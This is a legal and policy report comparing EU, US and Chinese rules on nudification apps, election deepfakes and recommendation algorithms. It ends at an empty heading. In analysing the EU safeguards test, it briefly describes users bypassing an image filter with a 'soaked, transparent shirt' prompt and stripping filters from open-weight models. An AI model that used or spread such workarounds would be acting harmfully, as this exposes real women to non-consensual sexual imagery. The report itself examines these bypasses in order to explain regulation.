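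The Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The law firm Cooley dates the text's final adoption to 29 June. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply. Systems already on the market are not exempt, according to Cooley.

### What the new points ban

Point (ba) forbids anyone to put on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes or alters realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It applies to "images, videos, audio or similar material", so it covers a cloned voice in a fake sex recording. It probably does not cover a pornographic story about a real classmate, though a language model can write one just as easily.

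The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes intimate parts as mainly the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A picture that leaves these covered falls outside the ban unless it shows sexually explicit activity. The preamble mentions clothes try-on apps as one lawful use. It also excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies and people who do not exist. "Realistic" refers to the person and not the scene, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon counts as realistic. People may also brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background, as long as the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

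Much of what Grok produced is therefore still lawful under Article 5. Seck and Maier warned in March that many of its pictures, such as those of women in bikinis, would not necessarily fall under the proposed ban, and the final text keeps that limit. A wider definition would also have covered holiday photos and swimwear advertising. But a stranger who makes a fake image of a woman bent over in a string bikini can humiliate her about as much as one who makes a fake nude.

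Point (bb) bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. It is stricter because consent is irrelevant and the child need not exist. It exempts people with a legal right to handle such material, including police investigators and testers who check whether a model will produce it.

A further paragraph, 1a, narrows both points. A provider breaks the ban only if its system meets one of two tests:

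- **Purpose:** making the banned material is what the system is intended for.
- **Safeguards:** the banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A design studio that makes posters with a poorly protected image generator does not break it, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. Only professional users count as deployers, so a boy who uses an app at home to make a fake nude of a classmate also seems to fall outside Article 5, although his country's criminal law may apply to him.

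### An undressing app, a general model and an altered one

A website that invites people to upload a photograph of a woman and see her naked fails the purpose test, whatever filters it has. The owner might rename it an "outfit changer", but the Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by its advertising, and undressing services advertise what they do. Even if the new name misled a regulator, the safeguards test would still apply because the site would keep producing nudes on request.

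An app may still offer to make nude images of people who consent. The preamble expects the provider to distribute the app in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be reliably collected and proven. Seck and Maier worry about privacy, especially for sex workers, who could have to prove their identity to a company that then holds a record linking their name to the images.

A general image model with weak filters is harder to judge. Suppose it refuses requests containing the word "undress", but regularly exposes a woman's breasts when someone uploads her photograph and asks for a soaked, transparent shirt. Users have posted the trick on a forum. The result is foreseeable, reproducible and possible without technical modification, so the case depends on the provider's safeguards. The preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests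 and outputs, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A provider that blocked the trick within days of the first report would probably avoid the ban, while one that ignored the forum for months probably would not.

"Sufficiently reduce" is difficult to apply to a large service. If people try to undress someone a million times in a week and the filters stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts, 1,000 pictures still get through. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the filters work very well or that the week was very harmful.

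Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself for anyone to download and run, so they cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. If a developer releases an image model with effective filters and a user retrains it on pornography and runs it at home, the retraining is presumably a significant technical modification, so the developer meets neither test. The preamble also says that regulators should consider a system's release strategy, "such as open-source releases", when deciding what corrective measures are reasonable. But users can sometimes disable a published model's filter by deleting a line or two of code. If that is not a *significant* modification, the developer could be liable for releasing a model with such an easily removed filter.

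In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had argued that whoever strips out the safeguards should be liable instead of the original provider. The final text mostly allows that. If the man who retrained the model opens a website where others can use it, he becomes the provider of an undressing app. If he keeps it for himself, he is probably not a deployer. If he only uploads the retrained model for others to download, he can argue that he supplied a model, not an "AI system", since the Act treats a model as one component of a system. A court might well reject that argument when the file has no other use, but the new text doesn't settle the question.

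### Whether "reasonable and adequate" is still a line

Seck and Maier accepted that the ban needed some allowance for safeguards, because no technical measure stops every such image. They objected that the drafts gave little detail on which measures would be enough, and that providers might interpret "effective" in their own favour. They wanted the law to require providers to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in enough detail for independent experts to check. The final text does not contain that requirement.

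Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann were more worried that the ban would be too broad. They wrote that holding providers responsible for every picture someone extracted by defeating a filter would make them liable for every conceivable use of their products and could damage open-source development. They proposed exempting systems whose safeguards users can bypass only with considerable effort.

For general models, then, the safeguards test is a standard, and for now a vague one. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. A company therefore has to guess whether its filters are good enough, at the risk of a heavy fine. The cautious response is to block all nudity, but that would also block lawful uses that lawmakers took care to protect, such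 as life drawing or diagrams for breast surgery.

The alternative was to ban only purpose-built apps, and Texas has done something close to that. Its AI statute, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This is a much brighter line, but xAI could defend Grok by pointing to its other uses, and even an undressing site might escape the ban by adding a tool for changing hairstyles. Such a rule would not have covered the episode that led the EU to legislate.

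The EU's combination seems the better choice. Regulators can act against an undressing site without debating filters, so the vagueness of the safeguards standard affects only the systems that a ban on purpose-built tools would have missed. The preamble ties that standard to the state of the art, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 may be inadequate in 2029 without any amendment to the law. But regulators must argue each case against a general model on technical evidence, and the company will hold most of it.

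### American laws on making, sharing and supplying

American lawmakers acted before the EU but focused on people who share the images. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in 2019, and by 2025 nearly every state had some law on the subject. Virginia's law applies to nude images "created by any means whatsoever", so it covers those made with Photoshop as well as those made with a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind most current image generators. But the person who shares the image must act maliciously and intend to coerce, harass or intimidate, and a teenager who shares one as a joke can deny both.

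In 2023, Texas made it a crime to produce or distribute a sexual "deep fake video" without the consent of the person it appeared to show. The offence did not cover still images, which are mostly what undressing apps make, until the legislature extended it in 2025. Texas remains unusual in punishing people for making such material even if they don't share it.

California's 2019 law lets victims sue people who disclose sexual deepfakes, and an amendment in force since January 2026 lets them also sue anyone who knowingly helps. If a company, such as a web host, keeps serving an undressing site for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does, the law presumes that it is helping, though the company can try to rebut this. The amendment covers businesses that Article 5 does not, because a host is neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI system.

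Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. If the image is a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

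| Law | Making the image | Sharing it | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(ba) | Banned for professional users | Left to other laws | Banned if the tool is meant for it or lacks adequate safeguards |
| Take It Down Act | Not covered | A crime; platforms must remove images on request | Not covered |
| Virginia | Not covered | A crime if malicious and intended to coerce, harass or intimidate | Not covered |
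| Texas | A crime | A crime | Banned only if that is the sole intent |
| California (civil law) | Not covered unless the maker discloses it | Victims can sue | Victims can sue those who knowingly help |

The US federal definition of a forgery may become a problem as labelling spreads. The image must be indistinguishable from an authentic one "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person". A defendant could argue that a visible "AI-generated" watermark makes a fake distinguishable, even though viewers still see a lifelike nude of a named woman. An image of a politician on the moon would raise the same difficulty. The EU's preamble avoids it because its test is only whether the person looks real.

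The First Amendment partly explains why American laws do not ban private creation. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI images of children in his own home. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material, but let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead. The government appealed. The images did not show real children, and courts are likely to be less protective when there is an identifiable victim. Even so, a state that bans making an image nobody else sees can expect a legal challenge.

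### Whether undressing sites survive

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024 under existing laws against deepfake pornography and unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of them had gone offline or blocked users in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. That is a good result for one city's lawsuit, but sites that block Californians are still open to nearly everyone else.

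New sites also take the place of old ones. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 undressing sites and found that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Most relied on ordinary American companies, with 62 using Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, closed without a court order in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service.

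Shortly before the EU ban applied, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, looked for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. The total includes some members whose names only appeared in search results for pages that may never have held a picture. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time.

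More members, 22, appeared on what the researchers call gateway pages, which show a politician's biography or official portrait next to a link to an undressing app so that visitors can make the picture themselves. The page generates nothing, and its owner may have no connection with the app's developer, so the ban on putting a system on the market does not clearly apply to it. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also found that Google's index still contained records of removed or seized sites for 26 members, and want search engines to drop a site entirely once authorities have seized it.

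Fines may not deter the smallest operators. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower. An undressing app with a turnover of €2 million a year therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, which its operator could treat as a business expense, although authorities can also order the app off the market. Many operators are outside the EU and hide their identity, so regulators will probably have trouble collecting fines from them, as they have with Clearview AI. Some member states still have no authority to enforce Article 5.

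The Commission seems to expect more from the companies through which people find the apps. On 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply, it sent information requests under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked what they were doing to stop users, including children, from reaching undressing apps through their services.

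## US state bans on election deepfakes

Between October 2024 and September 2026, federal judges blocked state laws on election deepfakes in California, Hawaii and Montana. Limits on sexual deepfakes have done better in court so far. In 2026 a judge twice refused xAI's requests to block Minnesota's new ban on undressing tools, partly because the company had been slow to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). Election laws are easier to challenge because they restrict what people say about candidates, and American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

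### How the laws work

Texas passed the first of these laws in 2019, making it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication shortly before an election. Later laws kept the same basic parts but covered more kinds of media and applied for longer periods.

| Law | When it applies | What it covers | Intent or harm | Parody and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | 30 days before an election | Video that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | No exception, though a parodist may not intend to deceive |
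| Minnesota (2023) | 90 days before an election; since 2024, also before party conventions and during absentee voting | Video, sound or images that a reasonable person would believe | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | No exception in the text |
| California, AB 2839 (2024) | From 120 days before an election to 60 days after | Audio or visual media that would falsely appear authentic | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result | Parody lawful only with a label |
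| Hawaii, Act 191 (2024) | February of an election year until the general election | Advertisements that a reasonable person would believe | Reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Any fake lawful with a label |

Limiting a ban to a short period before an election makes some sense, because the target of a fake released just before a vote has little time to respond. But the Texas law does not cover a video posted 31 days before an election, even if people keep sharing it until polling day.

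Texas's law is also the easiest to avoid in other ways. It covers only video, so it would not apply to the robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote. It punishes someone who both creates a video and causes its publication, so a campaign could argue that it only published a video somebody else made. Minnesota's law covers anyone who knowingly distributes a deepfake without the consent of the person it shows. A state or local candidate who breaks it must give up the nomination or office.

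### California's ban and free speech

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed two bills on election deepfakes that September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

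Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and issued his final decision in August 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). He found that the law restricted speech based on its subject, since it applied only to fakes about candidates, officials and voting. It also favoured one viewpoint, because it punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not those that flattered one, and it set easier terms for candidates and broadcasters than for everyone else. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

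California replied that it was banning only false records of events, and compared AB 2839 to laws against fraud and defamation. Its expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that deepfakes threaten it. But fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury. AB 2839 required only that harm was "reasonably likely", and it allowed anyone who received a fake to sue. He also found that California had not shown that defamation suits or fact-checking would be inadequate. His examples of fact-checking included Grok, the chatbot that people used a few months later to undress women in images on X.

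The exception for parody did not help the state either. It required a label so large that it would often fill the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

The judge also found the law unconstitutionally vague. An AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel other voters, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her. When he asked whether Kohls's video broke the law, the state's lawyer took no position, even though the video had helped to inspire the law. That uncertainty is a serious weakness in a bright-line prohibition.

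The order against AB 2839 protects only the plaintiffs, so California could in theory enforce the law against others, though any defendant would cite the ruling.

### California's duty on platforms

The second California law, AB 2655, failed for an unrelated reason. It required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). Mendez held that it was overridden by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred the state from enforcing the law against X and the video site Rumble. He did not rule on their free-speech claims.

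California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any other online platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that agreement ends if an appeals court sets the judgment aside. The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

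Section 230 and the First Amendment leave drafters little room. A state that punishes the person who posts a fake avoids Section 230 but has to satisfy the First Amendment. If it puts the duty on platforms instead, it has to comply with both. Congress could amend Section 230, but it cannot change the First Amendment by statute.

### Minnesota's law

Minnesota's law has lasted longer, mainly because no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. A district judge refused to block the law in January 2025, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit agreed in February 2026 in *Kohls v. Ellison*.

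Both courts held that Kohls had no standing to sue, because the law did not threaten him. He had labelled his videos as parody, so a reasonable person would not believe them, and they did not meet Minnesota's definition of a deepfake. Franson did have standing, because people could take the video for real without the label. A sitting governor and a US senator had thought it realistic. But she had waited 16 months to seek an injunction against a law she had voted for.

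This reading gives satirists an exception that the legislature did not write. Kohls's lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), objected in a petition for rehearing that the word "parody" was in the video's title and not in the video, while the definition depends only on how realistic the video is. The court denied the petition. The exception is also easily lost, since anyone who shares the clip without its title may be distributing a deepfake.

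X sued over the same law in 2025. In December the judge rejected its Section 230 claim for lack of standing, because Minnesota requires an intent to influence an election and X had not shown that it ever distributes deepfakes with that intent (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). The intent requirement helped the law survive a platform's challenge, but it also exempts platforms that distribute deepfakes without meaning to influence an election. The judge had put X's free-speech claims on hold during Kohls's appeal (internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025)), and Kohls's case is now waiting for possible coordination with X's.

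### Labels instead of bans

Hawaii's law let any speaker comply by adding a label, but it still failed in court. A video had to show a disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest text on screen, and a fake made from existing footage also had to cite the original. One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". She said she would rather not post than add a disclaimer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026).

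Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for O'Brien and the satirical site The Babylon Bee on 30 January 2026, three days before the law's restrictions were due to resume. She found that the law discriminated by content and by speaker (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Clay Calvert, who writes on the First Amendment, welcomed the decision in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) as a victory for satire.

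Montana's 2025 law came closer to a pure disclosure rule, requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Three candidates complained after a political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. The official in charge later said he would dismiss the complaints, but the committee's lawsuit continued. On 16 September 2026 a federal judge blocked enforcement against the committee and its treasurer, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The judge accepted the state's interest in protecting elections but found that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint and was too broad.

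Disclosure duties have not fared much better than bans in court. American judges treat a compulsory label on political speech as the government telling people what to say, and usually apply strict scrutiny. A better-drafted duty might do better. Judge Mendez criticised California for requiring labels on parody but not on more harmful fakes, and Montana's rule applied only to attacks. None of these cases involved a requirement to put a short, ordinary-sized label on every realistic fake of a candidate, flattering or hostile.

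### The 2026 midterms

While the courts were considering these laws, synthetic video became ordinary campaign material. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90 per cent of the ads. The spending figure covers paid promotion, so it would leave out a parody that someone like Kohls posts for free.

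By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Spending on them totaled $137 million, or roughly $620,000 per ad. Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Texas Senate candidate (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Republican groups also used AI to show opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

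Rogelberg reports that more than 70 per cent of the AI videos carried no disclosure. Many states require no label, so this figure does not measure violations. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of the missing disclosure to the patchwork of state rules. Most of the laws described here would not require a label on an ad that uses AI only for a shot of a factory.

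### Whether the definitions still work

When Texas legislated, "deepfake" mostly meant a face swap, and people usually made one of a politician to fool or amuse an audience, so the technique was a fair sign of deception. Hawaii's drafters were still thinking in those terms in 2024, when they named generative adversarial networks, the method behind many early face swaps. They also added "artificial intelligence" and "digital technology". These additions will keep the definition from becoming obsolete, but the list of techniques now excludes almost no campaign advertising, because campaigns make nearly all of it with digital technology.

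The definitions in all four laws therefore require more than the use of AI, and some of the other triggers hold up well. None of the laws covers an AI-generated shot of an empty factory, because it shows no candidate. Any of them could cover a realistic video of a candidate embracing Hillary Clinton at a rally that never happened, if the video met the tests of timing and intent or harm.

It is harder to write a ban that singles out deception. Suppose a campaign makes a lifelike video of its opponent reading aloud posts that she really wrote ten years ago. Minnesota's definition covers the video because she never made the recording, even though the words are hers. Printing an invented quotation beside her photograph would be more deceptive, but it would probably fall outside all four laws.

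Better technology has also caused the realism test to overreach, so that a once fairly narrow definition now covers much more satire under the same wording. In 2019 a low-budget parody was usually recognizable as parody, so a law limited to convincing fakes left most satire alone. Satirists can now produce a convincing voice or face as easily as anyone else. In the Harris video, for example, the joke was in the script while the voice sounded real.

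### Evidence that deepfakes change votes

The states have evidence that deepfakes deceive people, but much less evidence that they decide elections. California cited the New Hampshire robocalls, and its expert said deepfakes can change voters' choices, lead some people not to vote and reduce trust in results. As Mendez summarised it, this evidence described risks but did not measure votes gained or lost. Minnesota's case was weaker still, because the judge excluded one of its two expert declarations for citing a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

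The midterm spending does not show whether AI ads sway voters, because campaigns may choose them for their low cost. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many votes these ads changed. Producing one would be difficult because voters who saw them also saw many ordinary ads.

The laws might have failed even with better evidence. Mendez accepted that deepfakes were a danger without proof that they had changed votes, and AB 2839 failed because it covered too much. He suggested that California might instead punish false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. The first kind of law could cover the robocalls if they kept people from the polls, but it would not cover a fake picture of a candidate beside Hillary Clinton.

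## China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's main rules on recommendation algorithms depend much less on the state of the technology than American laws on election deepfakes do. The Chinese rules forbid companies to cause certain results, such as user addiction or unfair prices for regular customers, whatever kind of algorithm they use.

The CAC issued these provisions with the ministries for industry and public security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces consumer and competition law. They took effect on 1 March 2022. According to DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), they cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions, when a company uses them to provide information to users. The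 provisions therefore apply to a food delivery app that assigns orders to riders as well as to Douyin's video feed.

### What the provisions leave to judgment

| Subject | Operative words | What an official has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction and spending (Article 8) | No models "leading users to addiction or excessive consumption" | When heavy use becomes addiction, and whether the algorithm caused it |
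| Trending lists (Article 14) | No use of algorithms to "manipulate topic lists or search result rankings" | When choosing what to promote becomes manipulation |
| Prices (Article 21) | No "unreasonably differentiated treatment" based on consumers' preferences or habits | Which price differences are reasonable |
| Workers (Article 20) | Protect rights such as pay, "rest and vacation" | Which rights a worker has, and how hard an algorithm may push him |

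The article on workers imposes a duty instead of a ban, and the duty mostly refers to rights workers already have under other laws. Penalties are light. A company that breaks the articles on addiction or trending lists can be fined at most 100,000 yuan (less than $15,000), and only if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The articles on prices and workers have no penalties of their own, so officials have to rely on other laws.

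A feed that accurately predicts what people enjoy will keep some of them watching for hours. Article 8 gives no measure of addiction, so an official could apply it to nearly any successful video app or to none.

The rules ban platforms from manipulating trending lists but also require them to intervene in what the lists show. Under Article 11, platforms must fill their front pages and hot-search lists with information that fits "mainstream value orientations". Guangming Online's *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025) reports that Wang Gaofei, the chief executive of the social network Weibo, told a forum in March 2025 that 96 per cent of Weibo's trending current-affairs topics in 2024 came from media outlets, and that it gives extra weight to original posts by the media. That September the CAC took action against Weibo and the video app Kuaishou for letting celebrity gossip dominate their lists, according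 to Li's *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment* (2025). A list full of gossip may accurately reflect what people were searching for, so in practice manipulation seems to mean intervention that officials have not approved.

### The campaign of 2024 and 2025

The CAC ordered its first campaign on algorithms in April 2022, a few weeks after the provisions took effect (DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022)). It began another with the same three partners in November 2024. Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao lists the targets as repetitive feeds that trap users in "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists, exploitation of gig workers, price discrimination against regular customers, and general neglect of users' interests. Companies had until the end of December to inspect themselves. Officials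 were to check the results in January and complete their assessment by 14 February 2025, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024).

A checklist that came with the campaign turned some of the vague bans into requirements inspectors could check. Platforms had to let users skip choosing interest tags, see the tags used to pick their content, and switch off recommendations without constant prompts to switch them back on. They also had to publish how they rank trending topics, with examples, and keep logs of each topic's position and the data behind its popularity score. The checklist was much looser on addiction. Platforms had to set up a prevention mechanism and summarise its results for inspectors, but the checklist apparently set no limit on viewing time.

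Platforms responded with new features and explanations. Douyin announced ten transparency measures in January 2025, including a safety and trust centre (Global Times' *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025)). The centre's website, which explained how the feed chooses videos, opened in March and drew more than two million visits in under a year, according to Huanqiu's report on Douyin's interactive guide to its algorithm. Douyin also let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and Rednote added an "Explore More" button.

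That May, a CAC official said that some of the new features worked poorly, that recommended content was often of low quality, and that feeds still fell short of public expectations (Dou 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*). Neither the CAC nor the platforms appear to have published figures on whether users now see more varied content or spend less time watching.

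In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered platforms to publish the principles, aims and workings of their recommendation algorithms (MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025)). Article 16 of the provisions had required this since March 2022, so some large companies in the capital had probably not done it properly for more than three years.

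### Charging regular customers more

Long before the provisions, Chinese consumers complained about *shashu*, the use of data to overcharge loyal customers. In a 2019 survey by the Beijing Consumers Association, 88 per cent of respondents believed that platforms did this and about 57 per cent said it had happened to them, according to TechNode (2019). The travel sites Ctrip and Fliggy, named as suspects in the survey, denied doing so. The tourism ministry banned the practice on booking sites in 2020, as HKU Business School's *The Dark Side of Algorithms* notes.

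The best-known court case also came before the provisions. In July 2020 a woman surnamed Hu paid nearly 2,900 yuan through Trip.com, which operates Ctrip, for a Hilton hotel room. The hotel's invoice at checkout was for just under 1,400 yuan. She was a long-standing, high-tier member. In 2021 a court in Zhejiang province ordered Trip.com to refund the difference and pay her nearly 4,800 yuan in total. The ruling is often cited as the first in China to recognise such price discrimination, according to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026).

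Hu had unusually good evidence because the hotel gave her the lower price in writing. Most customers see one price at one moment, and only the platform knows what it showed everyone else. *杀熟大数据为何屡禁不止* (2024), a newspaper investigation, describes a passenger whose taxi fare rose from 11 to 13 yuan in under a minute after she left the app to answer a message. The app may have raised the fare because she came back to it, or because other people nearby had just ordered cars.

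Journalists found signs of the practice after the ban. In January 2024 a Legal Daily reporter searched for the same room at a Sanya resort at the same time from two accounts without coupons. The app showed a price of 2,910 yuan a night to the gold member and 2,699 to the ordinary one, according to 法治日报's *黄金会员比普通会员贵211元 APP订酒店遭遇大数据杀熟* (2024). Customer service said newly registered users got a discount, though the price breakdown didn't mention one. One test cannot show how common the practice is, but price discrimination was still a major source of complaints when regulators wrote new rules two years later, according to Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*.

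The company's excuse shows that "unreasonably" is open to interpretation, since discounts for new customers are ordinary business. Wang Xianlin and Cao Hui (2022), in *数字平台个性化定价的反垄断规制*, argue that personalised prices can exploit people but can also increase sales and competition. HKU Business School warns that strict price-fairness rules may encourage tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to. A firm that cannot offer a discount only to its rival's customers has to cut prices for everybody to win them, so it has less reason to undercut the rival.

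The 2024 checklist settled the simplest cases by requiring one original price for all users of the same product. It also required platforms to explain who can get each coupon. Cai thinks random discounts are generally safe, as are coupons for baby products sent to parents, but that a platform takes a legal risk if it then gives some of those parents smaller discounts because they earn more.

Guo Ru, a product manager who advises Rednote users on avoiding high prices, told Sixth Tone that openly different prices would now largely disappear, since anyone can document them with screenshots. She expected platforms to give new users large coupons and existing users small ones instead. If a room costs 2,700 yuan for everyone and the coupons are worth 300 and 50 yuan, the existing user still pays 250 yuan more.

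Two sets of rules that took effect in 2026 changed what triggers the prohibition. *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2026), which governs how platforms write their terms, forbids platforms to use those terms to charge different prices for the same product on the same conditions without the consumer's knowledge. Violations are handled under the consumer protection law, which allows fines of up to ten times the illegal gains. The rules on platform pricing, in force since 10 April, also bar sellers from doing this based on someone's willingness or ability to pay, preferences or habits, in PPC Land's translation.

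Under these rules, the main test is whether the company hid the price difference, which a regulator can check more easily than whether the difference was reasonable. According to Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026), a platform that charges consumers different prices must prominently disclose how it does so. A company could therefore keep charging new users less if it announced the practice, unless officials decided that the difference was unreasonable under the 2022 provisions, which still apply.

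Guo also said that most price discrimination works by recommending products that match what a user seems willing to spend, not by changing prices. A regular customer who sees only expensive rooms pays more than a newcomer who sees cheap ones, though each room costs everyone the same. A ban on different prices for the same product does not cover this practice.

Regulators have so far enforced the pricing rules mildly. The day before the rules took effect, the agencies said they had found pricing problems at some platforms and told those platforms to correct them (Zhang 2026, *China prepares for new online platform price rules*). Minor violations carry no penalty if they cause no harm and the company promptly corrects them.

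In July 2026, China's market regulator took 5.179 billion yuan from Trip.com in fines and confiscated gains under the anti-monopoly law, according to Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026). The company had used its control over traffic, its platform rules and technical tools to make certain hotels sign exclusive deals and offer it the lowest price on the internet. Regulators do not appear to have announced a comparable penalty for overcharging consumers.

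### Delivery riders

Food delivery apps use an algorithm to assign each order and set its deadline. Until recently, riders who arrived late typically lost part of their fee. A short deadline could therefore push riders to skip rest or ride dangerously, even if no manager told them to. In the 2024 campaign, Chinese authorities told platforms to inspect and correct algorithms that exploit delivery workers (Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024)).

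Meituan, a leading delivery platform, announced eight changes, including protecting against fatigue and publishing how it allocates orders. Wang Xiaowei (2025), in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, reported that Meituan told the Securities Times it would gradually end deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025 and reward good work instead. That would be a more concrete gain than anything the campaign achieved on addictive feeds.

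Whether riders are better off depends on details that only Meituan controls. Suppose a rider earned 5 yuan for a delivery and lost 2 if he was late. If he now earns 3 yuan plus a 2-yuan bonus for being on time, he faces the same pressure. The platform could also keep his pay steady and send fewer orders to riders who are often late. Neither change would obviously break Article 20, which sets no minimum delivery time and no maximum shift. If the rider has no employment contract, it is also harder to say how much rest the law entitles him to.

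No independent study appears to have measured riders' deadlines, earnings, hours or accidents before and after the changes. The evidence that conditions improved therefore comes mainly from the companies and the officials who pressed them to make the changes.

### Language models and shopping agents

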